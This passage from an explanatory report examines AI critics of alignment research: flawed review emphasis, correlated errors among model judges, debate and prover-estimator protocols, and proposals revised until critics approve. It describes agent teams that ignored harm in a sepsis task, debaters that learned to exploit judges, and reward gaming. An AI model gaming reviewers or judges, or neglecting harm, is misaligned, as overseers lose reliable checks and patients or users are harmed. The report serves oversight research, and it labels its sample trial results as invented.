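A critique can also mislead by giving the most space to the wrong problems. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They sorted the weaknesses in each review into local ones, such as missing details or procedural problems, and high-level ones about the submission's contribution, assumptions, interpretation or limitations. On average, 45 per cent of the weaknesses in human reviews were high-level, compared with 38 per cent in reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model.

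Gemma gave explicit reasons for its criticisms more often than human reviewers did. Its questions more often asked authors to connect several parts of the study, while human reviewers' questions more often pointed towards a specific revision.

The researchers then gave Gemma a prompt that stressed what expert reviewers care about, such as whether the evidence matches the claims. On a sample of 600 papers, the prompt had little effect on what Gemma criticised, with the share of high-level weaknesses rising from 38 to 41 per cent. It mostly changed how fully Gemma argued each weakness, raising its score from 1.8 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Human reviewers scored 1.6.

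Readers could easily mistake a well-argued objection for an important one. For example, an AI critic might write a careful paragraph, with reasons and caveats, on why the lie-detector team should train its probe five times. A busy human reviewer might write only "but you told it to lie", which is far more useful.

Gemma also sorted the reviews, and its labels agreed only moderately with people's. Most of the differences also appeared when another open model, Qwen3-32B, wrote or sorted the reviews. Stronger models may behave differently, and these figures don't measure whether the objections were correct.

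### Answers that make new work sound old

The models in Zyskind's study of novelty often failed to say plainly that a question was open, even when they judged it so. They also exaggerated how much earlier papers had done. On questions from newly accepted papers, 34 of 43 claims that a cited paper nearly answered the question were wrong. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

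Zyskind used other AI models to simulate researchers reading the answers. After a hedged answer, 84 per cent of the simulated readers advised the researcher to explain what the project would add to earlier work, compared with 23 per cent after a plain statement that the question was open. Only one answer in 240 led a reader to recommend dropping the project. Hedging therefore probably causes some unnecessary work and lost confidence, though nobody has tested this on people.

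Asking six models to state their judgement first, with all of them reading the same papers, raised the share of answers that clearly called the question open only from 52 to 63 per cent, because later paragraphs made the question sound partly answered again. Zyskind instead built the answer from the model's judgement and its checks of the papers, which were produced separately. This raised the share to 92 per cent but had mixed effects on the simulated readers.

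A team that asks its critic for a verdict on soundness should therefore check that the rest of the critique doesn't undercut that verdict. If the critic says the lie-detector study can't support its conclusion, then spends a page praising the sample size, the team may remember the praise more than the verdict.

### Predicting which idea will work

Readers might fully understand a critique and still back the wrong project, because research results are hard to predict. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) took pairs of methods from published papers and asked which one had scored higher on most of the benchmarks used to compare them. A pair might be two methods for getting around a model's safety training.

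Language-processing researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas in their own areas, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right 49 per cent of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and had access to the literature was right 64 per cent of the time. That comparison is weak on its own, because someone guessing on 45 pairs would usually score between 35 and 65 per cent. But the same system scored 77 per cent on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which luck can't explain. It got credit for a pair only if it chose the same idea regardless of which was shown first.

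Models without this training, including o3, scored only about 50 per cent. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. In neuroscience, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models beat experts at a similar task.

The trained system would make a poor critic, though, because it gives an answer without a reason. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning instead, accuracy fell to 48 per cent. The model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* writes out its reasons, but it too predicts only which idea will score higher. Even a perfect forecaster of scores might recommend the lie detector, because the lie detector would get a high score on its own test.

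### How ratings change once the work is done

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested expert ratings against finished research. They gave 43 researchers a randomly chosen idea each, 19 written by people and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent about 100 hours each carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from had rated them beforehand, and other experts rated the finished projects, also blind. Scores are out of 10:

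| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their scores fell much more after people carried them out. They ended up below the human ideas, although with 43 projects that final difference could be chance. Poor execution probably doesn't explain the larger drop, since reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups.

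Newer models may produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but that would not make the human ratings more reliable. Scores for an idea were mostly weakly related to scores for the finished project, and the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting tended to do worse once carried out. A critic whose advice moves a funder closer to the experts' first impressions may therefore not help the funder choose better research.

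### A trial for alignment proposals

None of these experiments had researchers judge alignment proposals with and without a critic. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes planned trials that combine human and AI evaluation, but they would evaluate social-science papers. A trial for alignment could work as follows.

The organisers collect 48 sound proposals and make a second version of each with one planted flaw. Independent experts confirm that each flaw would be fatal. Some flaws should be omissions, such as a missing control, because all seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. The critic reviews every version in advance, and the organisers choose the flaws so that it finds about half of them. The other half will show what readers do when a critic misses a flaw.

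They also collect 20 proposals that nobody has carried out, and commit to running all 20 whatever the readers think of them.

Each researcher reads ten proposals: four sound, four with a planted flaw, and two of those awaiting execution. Nobody sees both versions of the same proposal. The organisers randomly assign each researcher to one of three groups:

- The first group reads the proposals alone.
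- The second also reads the critic's critiques.
- The third reads useless critiques, which match the real ones in length, format and tone but make only true, trivial points.

The useless critiques control for the possibility that any criticism may make readers more suspicious or prompt a second look. They should not contain false objections, which could push readers towards wrong decisions and make the real critic look good by comparison. Readers have 45 minutes per proposal, including the time to read any critique, and aren't told which kind of critique they have. They shouldn't have to record a verdict before seeing the critique, because that would make them read the proposal carefully first, a habit that having a critic might weaken.

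### What to measure

The main measure is the share of correct decisions on the eight proposals with known answers. Researchers must also say why they rejected a proposal, so that the organisers can tell who found the planted flaw and who was right by accident. In the results below, which are invented, the critic does what it should and decisions still don't improve:

| | No critique | Useless critique | Real critique |
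|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected flawed proposals, flaw found by the critic | 50% | 55% | 80% |
| Rejected flawed proposals, flaw missed by the critic | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Rejected sound proposals | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| **Correct decisions overall** | **65%** | **65%** | **65%** |

Readers with the real critique rejected many more of the proposals whose flaws it had found. But they also missed more of the flaws it had not found and rejected more sound proposals, which cancelled out the advantage. A funder who worries more about accepting bad proposals than about rejecting good ones might still want this critic, since its readers rejected 60 per cent of all the flawed proposals instead of 50.

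Readers should also mark each objection as right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A team whose readers over-rely on the critic needs a more precise critic or more sceptical readers. Shorter critiques might help if readers under-rely on it.

For the 20 unfinished studies, readers forecast specific results, and the organisers score each forecast by its squared error:

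Error = (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose a researcher reads the lie-detector proposal without the critique and gives an 80 per cent chance that the probe will catch at least half of a model's unprompted lies. If it doesn't, the forecast's squared error is 0.8² = 0.64. Another reader, persuaded by the critique to say 30 per cent, would have an error of 0.3² = 0.09.

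### How many researchers it would take

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that human peer review catches fewer errors than people assume, so the trial's organisers should not expect researchers to have a high rate of correct decisions without a critic. They could assume a rate of 60 per cent, for example, and aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

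Judgements per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

Eight judgements by one person provide less information than eight by different people, because some researchers are stricter or more skilled than others. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.05, a study that collects eight judgements from each person needs 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many judgements in total as a study that collects one from each.

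Researchers per group = 353 × 1.35 ÷ 8 ≈ 60

Three groups would need 180 researchers. At 7.5 hours each and $150 an hour, their time would cost about $200,000. Running the 20 studies could cost more than that, unless the organisers chose small ones.

Recruiting 180 alignment researchers would be difficult, since Baig and colleagues had ten for *TASTE*. If the organisers aimed only to detect a rise from 60 to 75 per cent, 78 researchers would be enough, with 26 in each group. They could also include graduate students in machine learning, though a critic might help students more than it helps experts.

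Even the larger trial would probably be too small to detect the most worrying effect in the invented table, the fall from 50 to 40 per cent on flaws the critic had missed. Detecting it would take about 384 judgements of such proposals in each group, before any correction for repeated judgements. Sixty researchers reading two each would supply only 120. Organisers who mainly want to know whether critics make people careless should therefore use more proposals whose flaws the critic misses and fewer whose flaws it finds.

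## Do several critics make up for the faults of one?

Suppose five critics each miss 30 per cent of the fatal flaws in a batch of proposals. If their misses are independent, so that one critic's miss makes another's no more likely, almost nothing gets past all five:

Flaws that all five miss = 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2 per cent

Now suppose all five critics share a blind spot that contains 20 per cent of the flaws. If each critic still misses 30 per cent of all flaws, it misses every flaw in the blind spot and one in eight of the others.

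Flaws that all five miss = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 20 per cent

In this case the second critic lowers the share of missed flaws from 30 to about 21 per cent, and the other three together lower it by only about one more percentage point. A team that tested each critic separately would measure a recall of 70 per cent whether or not the critics tend to miss the same flaws, so it also has to check which flaws each one misses.

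### Pooling objections and counting votes

Litvak's 100 planted errors allow a rough version of this calculation with real critics. The 11 systems together caught 93, compared with 71 for the best one. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of errors missed by every system would have been about 0.02, but the actual number was seven. Running the same model three times didn't turn up any further errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

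Pooling also produces a lot to read. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Adding critics also increases false alarms as well as the number of faults caught. If each of five critics independently makes a false fatal objection to 10 per cent of sound proposals, 41 per cent of sound proposals will receive at least one (1 − 0.9⁵).

A team could instead act only on objections that most of the critics raise. That removes many false alarms, but it also discards any flaw that only one critic noticed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they usually picked the same wrong answer.

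Pooling therefore works better for objections than for verdicts. If one critic out of five points out that the lie-detector team instructed its model to lie, the team can confirm this by reading the plan. But if that critic only calls the proposal unsound, the team can't tell whether the critic is right.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers can express shared errors as an effective number of independent judges:

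Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, but people disagree on many of these pairs, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

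More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two chatbot replies was better. These are their results on 400 pairs:

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
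| All six of these models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six plus five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using models from different developers hardly helped. The errors of two leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42 on average, compared with 0.40 for two Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. Adding them slightly improved the vote of the six leading models, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better without them.

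Stronger models may share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Better critics should still miss fewer flaws, but adding a second critic will help less.

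All of these tests used questions with a fixed set of answers, and critics that write freely have more room to differ from one another. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared three versions of one paper-reviewing system, each built on a different model. About 32 per cent of the paragraphs flagged by at least one version were flagged by all three. This partial overlap fits Litvak's finding that pooling helps, although a flagged paragraph doesn't necessarily contain an error.

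### Do models favour text like their own?

A model that criticises its own proposal might be too lenient. Earlier experiments seemed to show that models prefer their own answers, but a model may choose its own wrong answer over a right one because it can't identify the right one.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Those answers often fooled the judges too. On average, these mistakes accounted for 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some models still showed a real bias towards their own answers. The judges were mostly small or old models, so current ones may differ.

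*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after analysing over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real peer review. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers, whether or not the papers were written with AI. Papers written with AI were weaker on average, so these reviewers seemed especially kind to them.

Hiding the author's identity would therefore remove only a small part of the problem, because a critic that is a copy of the writer would still share the writer's assumptions.

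### Making critics answer each other

Separate critiques leave the reader to work out which objections are right. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and they can narrow the argument until the judge has only one small point to settle.

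For example, one model might defend the lie-detector proposal and another attack it. The attacker argues that lies told on instruction differ from unprompted ones. The defender replies that a probe trained on one kind will detect the other. The attacker then cites a published experiment in which detectors did far worse on unprompted lies. The judge can look up that result without knowing how to build a probe.

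*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. Hearing from a single model that argued for one side did not help. The improvement is encouraging, but 58 per cent is only 8 points above chance.

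Debate had mixed results with model judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, though the fall could have been due to chance. Panels of models did no better. When similar models discussed a question as a panel, a lone member with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse happened in diverse panels. A team should therefore collect each critic's objections before the critics read one another's.

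Developers can also use debate to train models. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which debate training reduced attempts to game the reward, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### When the flaw is too hard to find

A debater can defend a false conclusion with an argument so long that its opponent can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they encountered it when people debated physics questions.

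Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten are true. A sound argument of the same length would look much the same, and a dishonest critic could also claim that it contains a mistake somewhere.

The lie detector's flaw is easy to point to once someone has noticed it. Obfuscation is a greater danger for a long safety case that draws on dozens of experiments.

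Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two then debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

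In the 100-step argument, the estimator might give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). To win, the prover must identify a wrong estimate, and it can't do so reliably if it can't locate the mistake either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power.

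Some correct arguments fail as well. If the estimator had given each step 99.9 per cent, the argument's chance would have been 90 per cent instead of 37. A conclusion that depends so heavily on tiny differences is unstable, and the method rejects it even if it is true. An honest prover needs a more stable argument, such as a set of overlapping tests that still supports the conclusion if a few of them are doubtful. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The result is mathematical, so it doesn't show that trained models would play this way.

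Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, argue that debate cannot yet handle a body of related evidence. Debate usually splits a claim into parts that together imply it, so combining the answers is simple. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how they are related. If ten lie-detector studies all rest on the same doubtful assumption, a judge could get the debate about each study right and still underestimate the overall risk.

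### Who is responsible for the whole?

Adding reviewers can also leave each one assuming that another will deal with a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

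Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built software that caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model performs as a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

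Srinivasan and colleagues tried having a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager approve each piece of work before it counted as finished. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat didn't reliably help either.

In the logs, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, and when they saw it causing harm they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. This may explain the gap. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the news task.

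Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, worked better than review, but the benefit varied by model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements for the system. It brought every model close to the single agent's level on both tasks, except Opus 4.6 on the news task.

These agents were building software, not criticising research, and only Claude models took part. But a panel of critics could easily fail in the same way. If one critic checks the data, another the statistics and a third the write-up, each might approve its part of the lie-detector proposal and miss the flaw, which is a mismatch between the test and the conclusion. A team could make one critic responsible for reading the whole proposal and checking whether the planned result would support the conclusion.

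### Proposals written to satisfy a critic

The critics' errors discussed so far have been accidental. But when a writer revises proposals until a critic approves, the process selects for flaws that the critic misses, even if the writer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a critic has a 20 per cent chance of approving a certain flawed proposal, and each rewrite leaves the flaw in place but has the same, independent chance of approval. After ten versions, the chance that the critic has approved at least one is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

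Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how easily this happens. They gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite that added no new science. A single rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The rewritten papers also became more like one another. A writer trained against the reviewers for weeks could presumably raise the scores further.

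Adding more AI reviewers might not offer much protection. In the same study, the AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with people's scores, so wording that raises one AI reviewer's score may well raise another's. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites adversarial tests in which AI reviewers gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

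One remedy is to plant new flaws in some of the latest proposals after each round of revision and check whether the critic still catches them. A fall in recall would be a sign that the writer had learned to get around the critic. The flaws have to be new because a writer or critic could learn a published set, and Litvak considers his own test useless for this purpose now that it is public. Models can produce such flaws in bulk, as they did for Ebadian and colleagues, but making them subtle takes some effort. Models caught Litvak's first set so easily that he had to start again. These tests can show that a critic has got worse at finding known kinds of flaw, but they don't fix the critic.

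Teams can also use critics from several developers. The evidence supports this for finding flaws, since the language models in Litvak's test together caught 91 errors. It gives much less support for treating their unanimous approval as proof, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors overlap strongly. A team could also hide one critic from the writer and use it only for the final check. If the other critics rate the writer's proposals more highly over time but the hidden critic doesn't, the writer has probably learned to match the other critics' preferences. A hidden critic with the same preferences might miss this, so it should be as different from the others as possible.

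The third remedy is held-out human review, in which people read a random sample of the approved proposals and the writer never sees their comments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* offers some support, because human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones. People then judged the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 57 per cent of judgements and the AI-written one in 33 per cent. The disagreement is probably smaller in general, because these were the most extreme pairs, and neither study shows that the people were right.

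The sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose 10 per cent of the approved proposals have a fatal flaw and the reviewers read 30.

Chance of finding nothing if they recognise every flaw = 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent

Chance of finding nothing if they recognise half of them = 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 per cent

Some reviewers should therefore be researchers who disagree with the proposals' assumptions, because they are more likely to recognise a flaw in them.
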